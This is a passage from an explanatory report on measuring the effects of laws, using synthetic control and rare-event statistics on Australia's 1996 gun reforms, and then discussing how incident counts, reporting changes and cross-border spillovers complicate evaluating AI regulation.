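The coding change cannot fully explain the gap between Australia and its synthetic version. Ramchand and Saunders note that the gap was widest in 2002, before the years that Chapman and his colleagues identified. Australian governments agreed to new handgun controls that year, but those controls cannot explain a gap that had already opened. The coding problem still affects part of the period that Bartos and his co-authors studied, so their estimate is probably too large.

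Duenow and Connelly's modelled data have a different weakness. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which supplied the figures, reassigns deaths to a likely cause when doctors recorded a vague or impossible one, such as back pain. These corrections can be large, and in Brazil they moved gun killings from third to seventh place among the causes of death. About 7 percent of Australian deaths had a vague or impossible recorded cause, compared with about 15 percent in Spain and Chile and 18 percent in Greece. The modelling therefore affects the synthetic country more than the real one, and an error in the rules for reassigning deaths could produce a gap between them.

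### The effect of averaging over five years

Duenow and Connelly also smoothed their homicide series. Each year's figure is the average of that year and the four before it, which keeps a single massacre from producing a spike but changes the shape and timing of the estimated effect. The figure for 1997 averages one year after the law with the four years through 1996. If the NFA had cut gun homicide by 0.20 at once and permanently, the smoothed gap would be 0.04 in 1997, 0.08 in 1998 and so on, reaching 0.20 only in 2001. The average over the seven years would be 0.14, about 29 percent too small. The growing gap would also make an immediate effect look gradual.

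The Port Arthur deaths also affect a smoothed series. Thirty-five deaths in a population of about 18 million are 0.19 per 100,000, or about 0.04 in a five-year average. If the modelled data include them all, they raise the Australian figure every year from 1996 to 2000 and then drop out in 2001. The published smoothed rate has its largest one-year fall in 2001, from 0.380 to 0.331. The massacre therefore makes the NFA look less effective before 2001, and the effect seems to jump when the deaths leave the average.

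Averaging also weakens one of Duenow and Connelly's significance tests. They ran a conventional *t*-test on the gaps before and after 1996, but neighbouring five-year averages share four of their five years and are far from independent. Degli Esposti and colleagues list *t*-tests among the unverified methods that some synthetic control studies use. The placebo tests are more reliable here because Duenow and Connelly smoothed the donors' homicide rates in the same way. When they repeated the analysis without averaging, the pre-law fit was worse, but the gap after the law remained.

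### When a good match misleads

A close match before the law is good evidence only if it reflects real similarity. With many donor countries and few years of data, some mixture will often fit because its random variation happens to resemble the treated country's, a problem called overfitting. That resemblance does not last, so the mixture and the treated country diverge after the matching period, and the analyst mistakes the gap for an effect of the law.

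Degli Esposti and colleagues recommend synthetic control partly because it works with fewer observations than an interrupted time series, which may need 20 to 30 before the law. But they say the synthetic country should match the real one over a long period. With four years of records on an AI harm and thirty possible donor countries, a nearly perfect match could easily arise by chance.

An analyst can test the method by holding back some of the years before the law. For Australia, the analyst could choose the weights using data from 1980 to 1990, then see whether the synthetic country still follows the real one from 1991 to 1996. If the two diverge before the law, the gap after it deserves little trust. Ukert and colleagues tested the 2016 JAMA model in a similar way, using false start dates.

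The freedom to choose the specification also raises the risk of a false positive. An analyst decides which years to match, which other characteristics to include, which countries to admit as donors and whether to smooth the data. If five versions of an analysis were independent, and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive. Real versions overlap, so the chance is smaller, but still above 5 percent.

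American studies of gun laws show how much these choices can matter. In 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun. One of the studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed used data from 1984 to 2005 and found 40 percent fewer gun homicides than in the synthetic state. Another used data from 1985 to 2017 and found 28 percent fewer. Both found a reduction, and the longer period may simply have diluted an early effect. The disagreement was greater over laws allowing people to carry concealed guns. A study of 33 states found that these laws raised violent crime by 13 to 15 percent after ten years, but a published commentary repeated the analysis and found that decreases were more common than increases.

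Duenow and Connelly made choices of this kind too. They in effect call their data-quality thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", but a looser rule that let Colombia, Mexico, Portugal and Poland back in only slightly weakened their results for gun deaths. For deaths by other means, matching three years did not fit homicide well, so they matched every fourth year from 1980 to 1996 instead. Changing a specification to improve the fit to the years before the law is legitimate, because the analyst need not look at what happened afterwards. However, readers usually can't tell whether the specification was instead chosen after seeing the estimated effect, which would not be legitimate. Publishing the specification before the law takes effect would remove this doubt, and there is still time to do so for AI laws with distant start dates.

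### Countries that no average can match

An average cannot be higher than its highest component. In Duenow and Connelly's data, gun homicide rates range from 0.016 to 7.1 per 100,000, and no average of the other countries can match the country with the highest rate. Similarly, a synthetic United States built from other countries' private investment in AI would fall short of the real one.

In the fraud example, suppose the country with the law had rates of 12 and 10 before it and 8 afterwards. The best mixture is country A alone, which had rates of 10 and 8 before the law and 7 afterwards. The treated country ends up 1 above its synthetic version, so the law appears harmful. But the treated country was already 2 above it before the law. If that gap had stayed at 2 without the law, the treated country's rate would have been 9, so the law lowered it by 1.

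Rare outcomes also make it hard to find a match. Degli Esposti and colleagues criticise a study of laws on storing guns away from children in 22 American states. The study found fewer youth gun suicides in nine states and no effect in the other 13, and its author suggested that the laws were less effective than earlier research had implied. In small states such as Rhode Island, however, youth suicides are so few that the yearly rate fluctuates too much for any mixture of other states to match. A finding of no effect may therefore mean only that the synthetic state was a bad match.

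A common remedy is to drop the countries that fit badly. When Duenow and Connelly compared the size of the gaps, they removed any placebo country whose error before the law was more than three times Australia's. But when a study averages the effects of many laws, dropping the places that fit badly can bias the average, because the laws may have worked differently there.

### When one donor has a shock of its own

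Synthetic control assumes that nothing unusual happens in the donors after the law. The assumption is riskiest when one donor has most of the weight. With Spain at 81.5 percent, a rise of 0.10 in Spanish gun homicide for reasons specific to Spain would add about 0.08 to the counterfactual and make the NFA look that much more effective.

When Duenow and Connelly removed Spain from the donor pool, Ireland and Japan gained weight and the gap remained about the same. They also plotted the trends in their main donors and found no major change, although Spain's long decline seems to have ended in the early 1990s.

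The study defined main donors as countries with a weight above 25 percent, which left out Chile at 18.4 percent. Synthetic Australia's gun homicide rate rose by 0.089 between 1996 and 2003. A rise of about 0.11 in Spain alone could have caused this, as could a rise of about 0.48 in Chile alone. Removing Spain does not rule out Chile as the cause. Japan and Ireland have had few gun homicides, so any mixture that reaches Australia's level must still include a country with a much higher rate. Removing each donor in turn, including Chile, would be a better test.

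Donors can also pass similar laws themselves. Researchers in the American studies excluded states that had adopted a policy like the one they were testing. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that the study by Bartos and his co-authors did not specifically exclude countries with buybacks. New Zealand, which has nearly three-quarters of the weight for suicide by other means in Duenow and Connelly's analysis, tightened its gun laws in 1992. If that reform led some New Zealanders to switch methods, synthetic Australia already includes some of that switching. The treated country's law can also affect donors, which is a particular risk when AI companies sell the same product everywhere.

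### Newer versions of the method

Augmented synthetic control deals with imperfect matches. It starts with the ordinary weights and then corrects for the difference that remains:

Corrected synthetic(t) = Synthetic(t) + (prediction for the treated country − weighted average of the predictions for the donors)

The predictions come from a separate statistical model based on the years before the law. In the simplest version, each country's prediction is its own average before the law, which gives the correction of 2 cases in the fraud example. Unlike ordinary synthetic control, the corrected estimate depends on extending a pattern beyond the donors' range. If the treated country's excess would have shrunk even without the law as fraud fell everywhere, adding the full 2 cases makes the law look too effective.

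Generalized synthetic control estimates the common influences, f(t), from the donors, and estimates the treated country's sensitivity to them from its record before the law. It multiplies the two to project what would have happened without the law. This allows the treated country to lie outside the donors' range. The method needs enough donors to identify the common influences and enough years before the law to estimate the sensitivity, so it is unlikely to help a study with a short record.

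Both versions can analyse many places that adopt a law at different times. Many of the American studies built a separate synthetic state for each adopter and averaged the results. Degli Esposti and colleagues consider this unwieldy and possibly biased, because the same donor states appear repeatedly. The newer versions estimate the effects together and can produce confidence intervals. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) explains how to apply synthetic control and difference-in-differences to staggered adoption.

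These advances help less with a single national law. A better correction for poor fit is useful, but there is still only one treated country. The advances will help analysts much more if a dozen countries pass similar AI laws over several years.

### What the RAND review made of the evidence

Ramchand and Saunders published their review of the NFA for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2018. They updated it in April 2021, in time to include the study by Bartos and his co-authors but not the one by Duenow and Connelly. They accepted only studies with original analysis, data over time and formal statistical methods, leaving 11 studies of suicide and 10 of homicide.

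Like Hemenway, they object to testing for a change in a single year, as almost all the researchers did. They also question why many looked for a change in the speed of the decline, since a single buyback should lower the suicide rate once, and there is no obvious reason for it to fall faster every year afterwards.

On that view, the relevant result from the 2016 JAMA study is the immediate change rather than the trends that Kleck and others argued over. Gun suicide dropped by about 35 percent at the time of the reforms (95 percent confidence interval, 27 to 42 percent). Total suicide showed no immediate change (interval from a 7 percent fall to an 8 percent rise).

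Most of the studies in the review found that gun suicide declined faster after the NFA. Klieve, Barnes and De Leo found this for Australia as a whole but not for Queensland, where they considered the death records to be better. Queensland had surrendered guns at about the national rate, so this is some evidence against an effect, though one state's yearly figures are noisy.

For homicide, Ramchand and Saunders found the evidence weak. None of the five studies in an earlier review by McPhedran had detected a significant change in the trend for gun homicide, and later work was mixed. Ramchand and Saunders considered only one result convincing, McPhedran's 2018 finding of a sudden drop in the number of women killed with guns. The NFA denied gun licences to people under domestic violence orders, which may explain the drop. But the rate then fell more slowly than it had before 1998. Bartos and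 his co-authors found a large reduction in total homicide, but Ramchand and Saunders did not take this to show that gun homicide had fallen, and the problem with the death records supports their caution.

Their main doubt about suicide was that deaths by other means had fallen too, as four of the studies they reviewed had found. Critics had raised the same objection to the 2016 JAMA study. In Duenow and Connelly's figures, suicide by other means fell by about 9 percent between 1996 and 2003 in both Australia and the synthetic country, which is mostly New Zealand. Because the donor countries shared this decline, it does not need a cause specific to Australia, although New Zealand may have had its own prevention programmes. Gun suicide fell by 51 percent in Australia over the same years and by 29 percent in the synthetic country, so a general decline in suicide is less likely to explain the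 whole fall in gun suicide than it seemed in 2021.

The review has not been continually updated with new evidence. RAND (2026) ended the project behind it in January, ten years after starting it, with updates that focused on American gun laws and mass shootings.

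## What can be counted when the harm is rare or newly reported?

Many people judge the National Firearms Agreement (NFA) by whether it stopped massacres like Port Arthur. *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims from 1979 to 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. This difference looks far more decisive than anything in the suicide and homicide records.

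### Thirteen, then none

Thirteen shootings in 18 years is about 0.72 a year. At that rate, the 17 years from 1997 to 2013 would have brought about 12 more. If shootings happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is:

Chance of none = e^(−expected number)

With 12.3 expected, the chance is about 1 in 215,000.

This calculation treats 0.72 as the true rate, though a true rate a third lower could easily have produced 13 shootings. A safer method takes the 13 shootings as given and assumes the rate never changed. Each shooting then had an 18 in 35 chance of falling in the first 18 years, so the chance that all 13 did is (18/35)^13, or about 1 in 5,700. That is nearly forty times larger than the first calculation's result, but still very small.

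In 2018 Chapman and his co-authors published a formal test of a longer record, which freerangestats.info's *Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (2019) reproduces step by step. They compared the 210 months before the reforms, which had 13 mass shootings, with the 260 months after, which had none. At a constant rate, the expected numbers would have been 5.8 and 7.2. The probability of a record this uneven if the rate had not changed was 0.0000047. Because 13 events is a small sample, they then replaced the textbook formula with 20 million simulated records, which gave a probability of 0.0000069.

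Medical Xpress' *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018), a press release, reported this as odds of one in 200,000 that the 22-year absence was due to chance. The test actually gives the probability of such a record if the rate had stayed the same. A probability this low is a reason to believe that the rate fell, but the test provides no evidence on whether the NFA caused the fall.

### Four deaths or five?

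Critics have attacked the threshold of five. McPhedran (2019) wrote that most research uses four, and that activists "simply revised their definitions upwards" when shootings continued after 1996. In September 2014 a farmer at Lockhart, New South Wales, shot dead his wife and three children, which counts as a mass shooting under a threshold of four but not five. The accusation doesn't fit Chapman, who was already using five in 2006, but it fits public debate better. Three years after Lockhart, InDaily's fact-check *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017) stated "with certainty" that there had not been a single mass shooting since the reforms.

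Alpers and Ghazarian (2019), in *Australia's 'Perfect Storm' of Gun Control*, say that the common definition in 1996 used a threshold of five and concede that it excludes most family killings. An analyst studying family killings should prefer the lower threshold.

Later shootings also ended the run of zeros. In May 2018, two months after the one-in-200,000 result appeared, a man at Osmington, Western Australia, killed six members of his family. A gunman killed four people in Darwin in June 2019, and the Bondi attackers killed 15 in December 2025. The next month, Chapman's blog post *"Decent law abiding shooters" pose no public risk. Oh wait …* (2026) counted two mass shootings in 30 years. It gave the threshold as four deaths, but the count is correct only if the threshold is five.

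The table repeats the calculation of how the shootings would have split before and after the NFA, with different choices about what to count. The last column gives the chance of a split at least as favourable to the NFA if the rate had never changed.

| What is counted | Before July 1996 | After | Chance under a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more deaths, to February 2018 | 13 | 0 | 1 in 35,000 |
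| The same, without Port Arthur | 12 | 0 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Five or more deaths, to November 2026 | 13 | 2 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Five or more before, four or more after, to November 2026 | 13 | 4 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Public shootings with five or more deaths, to February 2018 | 4 | 0 | 1 in 25 |
| The same, to November 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 16 |

The fourth row is deliberately biased against the NFA, because it applies the looser threshold only to the years after the agreement. Even so, the fall still looks real. Port Arthur prompted the law, so it had to fall in the "before" period, but leaving it out also makes little difference because 12 other shootings remain.

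The evidence is much thinner for public massacres, the kind a ban on rapid-fire guns might be expected to prevent. Bricknell, Lemieux and Prenzler, in *Mass shootings and firearm control*, identified 12 shootings between 1981 and 2013. Eight took place in a victim's home, apparently without semi-automatic guns. The other four were public, and the main weapon in each was a semi-automatic rifle. A drop from four such events to one or none could happen by chance.

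Langmann goes further in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*. He excludes six of Chapman's 13 events as "sprees" with two or three victims at a time, which he says any gun would have allowed, and says that five of the remaining seven involved guns the NFA did not ban. That leaves two events, which is hard to reconcile with the four public shootings that Bricknell and colleagues describe. Kleck had also wanted to reclassify shootings in which the gunman moved around, but Chapman and Alpers rejected this as an attempt to win by redefining mass shootings.

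### Was the decade before 1996 abnormal?

All the chances in the table assume that the shootings were independent. Copycat attacks would break that assumption. If the 13 shootings were five separate bursts, the chance that all five fell before the reforms would be about 1 in 56 instead of 1 in 35,000.

Chapman and his co-authors checked for copying. For each window length up to 18 months, they found the largest number of shootings in any window of that length and compared it with simulated records in which shootings were independent. The most suspicious length was seven months, because four shootings occurred between June and December 1987. Only 4.9 percent of the simulations had at least four shootings in a seven-month window. After they corrected for having picked the most suspicious length, the figure was 9.5 percent. They did not reject independence, but with 13 events the test had little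 chance of detecting moderate copying.

An 18-month window is also too short to test the main rival explanation. In The Conversation's *Regulating people, not just guns, might explain Australia’s decline in mass shootings*, McPhedran counted 13 shootings with four or more deaths between 1964 and 2014, nine of them between 1987 and 1996. She suggested that this decade was unusual, perhaps because of the recession, and that the decline afterwards was a return to normal.

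Her figures leave three shootings for the 23 years from 1964 to 1986. At that rate, Australia would have expected about 2.4 in the gap between Port Arthur and Lockhart, and the chance of none would have been about 9 percent. But three is too low, because at least five men killed families of that size in those years, including one at Toowoomba in 1975 and one at Tweed Heads in 1982. With five, the chance of none falls to about 2 percent. A return to normal is therefore a possible explanation but not a strong one, and the missing cases show how much a rare-event calculation depends on which cases are listed. Chapman's list also omits Tweed Heads, which would have strengthened his case.

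McPhedran also argued that stricter licensing probably mattered more than the gun bans, because most earlier mass shooters would now fail the checks. Licensing was part of the NFA, so this would be an argument about which part of it worked. The evidence is mixed. Bricknell and colleagues could establish the licence status of eight offenders, seven of whom had held a licence. One of the Bondi gunmen was also licensed and had six registered guns.

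### The New Zealand comparison

New Zealand did not ban the guns that Australia banned in 1996, so its record is an obvious check on the ban's effect. McPhedran and Baker compared the two countries in 2011. According to Gun Watch (2013), a gun-rights blog that reprints their abstract, they found 12 mass shootings in Australia and four in New Zealand since 1980, and none in either country after 1997. WiSH's *Mass Shootings* (2011), a release from a women's shooting organisation that McPhedran chaired, concluded that the bans could not explain Australia's years without mass shootings. It suggested instead that unemployment had driven a cluster of shootings in both countries in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the stable economy afterwards had ended it.

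Four shootings are too few to support that conclusion. If New Zealand's rate had stayed the same over all 31 years, the chance that all four fell in the first 17 would have been about 9 percent. The gap after 1997 is therefore weak evidence that the rate fell without a ban, but it could also be luck. The gap ended in March 2019, when a gunman with semi-automatic weapons killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand then banned most such weapons.

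Langmann also compares the United Kingdom before and after it banned semi-automatic rifles in the late 1980s. It had five shootings with four or more deaths in the 37 years before the ban and four in the 36 years after, a difference he notes is not statistically significant. But even if the ban had halved the rate, there would have been about a 23 percent chance of four or more such shootings, so the British record cannot rule out a large benefit.

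### Ten quiet years after an AI law

Australia had at least 13 mass shootings to count, but a country that passes a law to prevent AI disasters may have had one or none. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would have one AI disaster every 20 years on average, and that its law halves the rate. Over ten years, the expected number is 0.5 without the law and 0.25 with it.

| Disasters in ten years | Chance without the law | Chance with the law | Factor in favour of the law |
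|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Two | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The last column divides the chance of each record with the law by its chance without the law, which shows how far the record should move someone's opinion. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the law halves the rate or does nothing should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that it works at 56 percent. The record would become ten times as likely with the law as without it after about 92 such years. If disasters were expected only once a century, ten years without one would be just 1.05 times as likely with the law as without it.

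A single disaster would count against the law by a factor of about 1.6. Politicians would probably treat it as proof of failure, but even if the law had halved the risk, there would be about a 22 percent chance of at least one disaster in ten years.

Counting several countries together helps. Ten countries with similar laws and ten years each without a disaster would give a factor of about 12, but only if disasters in those countries would have been independent. That is doubtful when all ten use the same few models.

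Starting the evaluation just after a disaster distorts the comparison far more here than it did in Australia. If the country has its first disaster in its fifth year of heavy AI use and legislates at once, the earlier rate is one disaster in five years. At that rate, the next ten years would bring two, with only a 14 percent chance of none, so a decade without a disaster would look like a success. But the disaster prompted the law. Excluding it leaves no disasters before the law, so a decade without one can't show an improvement.

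### What AI incident databases count

Common harms, such as fraud or wrongful rejections by hiring software, give analysts more data than rare ones, provided someone counts them consistently.

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event under one number. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

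Instead of relying on submissions, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news coverage from around the world, pick out articles about harm involving AI, and group them into events. The OECD separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. Automated collection finds many more events than volunteers can, but the software may misread an article or split one event into several.

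Both sources depend heavily on what journalists publish. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never learn that software was involved, so no article appears. Complaints that companies settle privately also go unreported, and coverage is probably better in some countries and languages than in others. The totals can rise because AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or editors have become more interested in the subject. The number of incidents per use would be more informative, but neither source records how often people use the systems involved.

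The counts for one country are also small. If a mid-sized country accounted for 2 percent of the 233 incidents, it would have about five a year, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by two.

### When the law changes the count

Some AI laws create a new source of data by requiring companies to report harm. The EU AI Act, for example, obliges providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. These reports should be more complete than news coverage, but they are hard to compare with anything from before the law, because:

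Recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone reports

In this invented example, the law works and the recorded number still rises every year:

| | Year before the law | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 800 | 700 |
| Share reported | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 320 | 420 |

An analyst using an interrupted time series would conclude that the law had increased the harm more than sixfold in its first year. As with Australia's miscoded homicides, a control country would not correct the error.

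Comparing the years after the law with each other is safer, but only once the share of incidents reported has stopped changing. In the example, that share is still rising in the second year. A government could avoid much of the problem by requiring reports a year or two before its other rules begin. Analysts can also look for an outcome that people count the same way before and after the law, such as the fraud losses banks already record, though those records may not show whether a cloned voice was involved.

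### Compliance, behaviour and harm

Evaluators often measure compliance or company behaviour, which are easier to measure than harm to people. Compliance means that companies do what the law says, such as posting a notice. Company behaviour includes changes that the law may prompt but doesn't require, such as dropping a risky product. A company can comply fully and still use a discriminatory tool, or fix the tool without doing the required paperwork.

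New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows that even compliance can be hard to measure. It covers automated tools that employers use to make, or substantially assist, hiring and promotion decisions. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these disclosures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

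Of the 391 employers, 373 published no audit, but this does not show that they broke the law, because the law leaves each employer to decide whether its tool is covered. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on their own judgement enough to put the tool outside the law. It may have stopped using the tool because of the law, a change in behaviour that leaves no record. Or it may be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the absence of a disclosure is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

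The rate of compliance could be anywhere from 5 percent, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100 percent, if only the 18 that published the audit used them. Checking more websites would not narrow that range, because the number of employers with covered tools is unknown, and the law does not require employers without one to say so.

Inspectors with legal powers can do better, though their results depend on how hard they look. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential violations.

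The published audits are also a poor guide to discrimination. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above that. Employers with worse results had a reason to drop the tool or decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published ratios may be better than those of the tools in use. To find out whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, an analyst would need data on hires and rejections by race and sex from before and after July 2023, which the law does not require anyone to publish.

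## What happens when AI models and companies cross the border?

Comparing a country with a neighbour or a synthetic country works only if the law has no effect in the places used for comparison. Economists call this the assumption of no interference, and Abadie (2021), one of the inventors of synthetic control, regards it as a strong restriction. It was fairly safe for Australian gun deaths. Spain and Chile made up almost all of Duenow and Connelly's synthetic Australia for gun homicide, and a farmer handing in a rifle in Queensland in 1997 did not change anyone's chance of being shot in either country.

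Researchers such as Leigh and Neill usually mention Australia's sea border because it made the National Firearms Agreement (NFA) easier to enforce. The border also made comparisons with other countries more reliable, because the reform had few ways to affect gun deaths there.

An AI law has little of this protection. A company can serve customers in a hundred countries from one data centre, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them across a border.

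### How a spillover changes the estimate

A spillover is an effect of the law in the places the analyst uses for comparison. The analyst subtracts the change in those places, and so subtracts the spillover too:

Estimated effect = effect at home − effect on the comparison countries

Suppose a law prevents 20 cases of some harm a month in the country that passed it, and an analyst compares that country with a neighbour of the same size. The figure is invented.

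| What happens abroad | Effect at home | Effect on the neighbour | Estimated effect | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Companies change one global product | −20 | −12 | −8 | −32 |
| Ten cases move abroad | −20 | +10 | −30 | −10 |

Only the estimate in the top row is right. The law does the most good when companies change a product they sell in both countries, but that case has the smallest estimated effect. The estimated effect is largest when half of the harm moves next door, which is when the law does the least good. Someone who used the estimates to choose between these two laws would choose the worse one.

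With a synthetic country, each donor's spillover biases the estimate in proportion to that donor's weight. Suppose the true effect is −20, and spillover reduces harm by 12 in a donor with half the weight. If the other donors are unaffected, the estimate is −20 + 6, or −14. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024) point out in *The inclusive synthetic control method* that a donor with a small weight adds little bias unless its spillover is very large.

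The donors with the largest weights may also be the most exposed to spillovers. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, warn that if spillovers follow the links that make places move together, synthetic control will tend to select the affected places. Countries whose AI use has grown at a similar pace are likely to use the same companies' chatbots, so a change to those chatbots would reach all of them.

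### Companies that change the product everywhere

Running separate versions of a product costs money, so a company may apply the strictest rule to all its customers. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. Comparing countries then understates the law's effect, and if the company treats every country identically, the estimated effect is zero however much the law achieved.

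*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that some chatbot providers tailor their privacy terms to particular places. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic adds a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta has separate AI terms for the UK. But rights that derive from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also appear in policies that don't cite its articles. The study takes this as a sign that the GDPR's practical influence is wider than the explicit references suggest.

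This evidence covers what privacy policies say, and a company can promise the same rights everywhere but handle requests more carefully in Europe. Other countries also have privacy laws with similar rights, so a clause that resembles the GDPR may come from one of those laws. Still, an analyst who used Canada as a comparison to measure the GDPR's effect on chatbot users would have to ask how many Canadians already had some of its protections.

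### Products that arrive late or not at all

A company can also keep its product out of the place where a law applies. In June 2026 Apple announced that the new AI version of its voice assistant, Siri, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple gave no release date and said regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms.

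If Apple's plans for other countries stayed the same, the comparison is sound, and the rules prevented whatever harm and whatever benefit the new Siri would have brought to Europe. But it is hard to tell which rules had this effect. An analyst who saw Europeans fall behind in their use of AI assistants in late 2026 might blame the AI Act for an effect of the Digital Markets Act. The choice of donor countries matters too. Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, reports that users in China would also have to wait, so a synthetic EU that included China would hide part of the delay.

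The broadest count of delays comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. According to Figueiredo (2026), its researchers examined 375 large language models and found that 11 percent reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent in the UK. They attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but cautioned that enforcement might change this.

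The four-point difference does not measure the GDPR's effect, because the UK kept very similar data protection rules after leaving the EU. Subtracting the British figure removes delays that those rules caused in both places. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) describes the 11 percent as a comparison with the United States, which has no equivalent federal law. That comparison is better for measuring the effect of data protection rules, but the United States also differs from Europe in many other ways.

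GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in either place in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies had become better at compliance, or that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so someone comparing the periods before and after that date would see delays disappear soon afterwards and might wrongly credit the Act.

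Another government can also cause the delay. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the version of its Mythos model that it offered to selected organisations. If Europeans lose a model this way and Americans keep it, a synthetic EU built partly from US data will make the effect of a US decision look like an effect of European law.

### Companies that move

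When a company moves from the treated country to a comparison country, the analyst counts the move twice. Suppose the EU and the UK each have 100 AI start-ups, and ten move from the EU to the UK because of an EU law. The EU now has 90 and the UK 110, a difference of 20, although the EU lost only ten.

Claims that AI laws are already driving companies abroad need care. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) writes in *歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展* that a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said about 30 percent of the most promising EU start-ups and growing companies had moved out, and named strict and complicated regulation as a main reason. The report covers regulation in general, including the Digital Markets Act, so the 30 percent is not evidence about any single AI law. The trend may also be older than the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gave nearly the same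 share for billion-dollar companies founded in Europe from 2008 to 2021, and the Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021.

Moving its head office would not take a company outside the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, and systems whose output people use there, wherever the provider is based. To escape it, a company would have to distance its products from the European market, perhaps by restructuring so that someone else puts them on sale. Companies have a financial reason to try, because compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs, according to estimates cited in the paper. But Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing so, and relied mostly on examples from other areas of law.

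### Users who go around the law

People can also cross the border to shop. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) gives the example of Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks. Purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people drove out to shop. Those areas are also the obvious controls, since their residents are similar to the city's. Comparing Philadelphia with them would make the tax look more effective than it was, as with the law in the bottom row of the table.

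Cao and Dowd found the same pattern in the best-known synthetic control study, which examined California's 1989 cigarette tax. They estimate that Nevada, which borders California, sold nearly 27 more packs per resident in the second year than it would have without the tax. Nevada made up about 23 percent of the original synthetic California, so those sales would have added about six packs per person to the tax's apparent effect that year. After adjusting for spillovers, Cao and Dowd found no statistically significant fall in California's sales in 1989 or 1990, though the later decline remained. They think the delay makes sense for an addictive product, because smokers are unlikely to quit as soon as the price rises.

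Nevada had about 1.2 million people and California about 30 million, so the extra packs in Nevada came to only about one pack a year for each Californian. When a small share of a large country's activity moves to a small neighbour, it can change the neighbour a lot. An analyst studying an AI law in a large market should be wary of giving much weight to a small country where the affected companies or users might go.

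Users may not need to travel to reach an AI service that their country restricts. They can connect through a foreign server, as many Italians did when their regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, or they can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that open-source models match a new capability in the leading models after about six months. It also notes that the AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends once a model is powerful enough. That gives regulators power over the developer, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

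Downloads of open-weight models reduce a law's effect at home without necessarily changing anything abroad. Suppose a law keeps a dangerous feature out of a country's commercial chatbots and prevents 20 cases of harm a month, until an open-weight model with the same feature arrives after six months. If everyone who wants the feature then switches, the law prevents 120 cases, an average of five a month over two years. A comparison with other countries can measure this smaller effect correctly if the police record the harm in the same way whichever tool the offender used. If the only figures come from commercial providers' reports, the analyst will keep seeing a reduction of 20 a month.

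### Governments that copy the law

When a country in the comparison group passes a similar law, it can no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without one. If countries with half the weight in a synthetic control adopt an equally effective law, a law that cuts harm by 20 units will appear to cut it by only 10 units.

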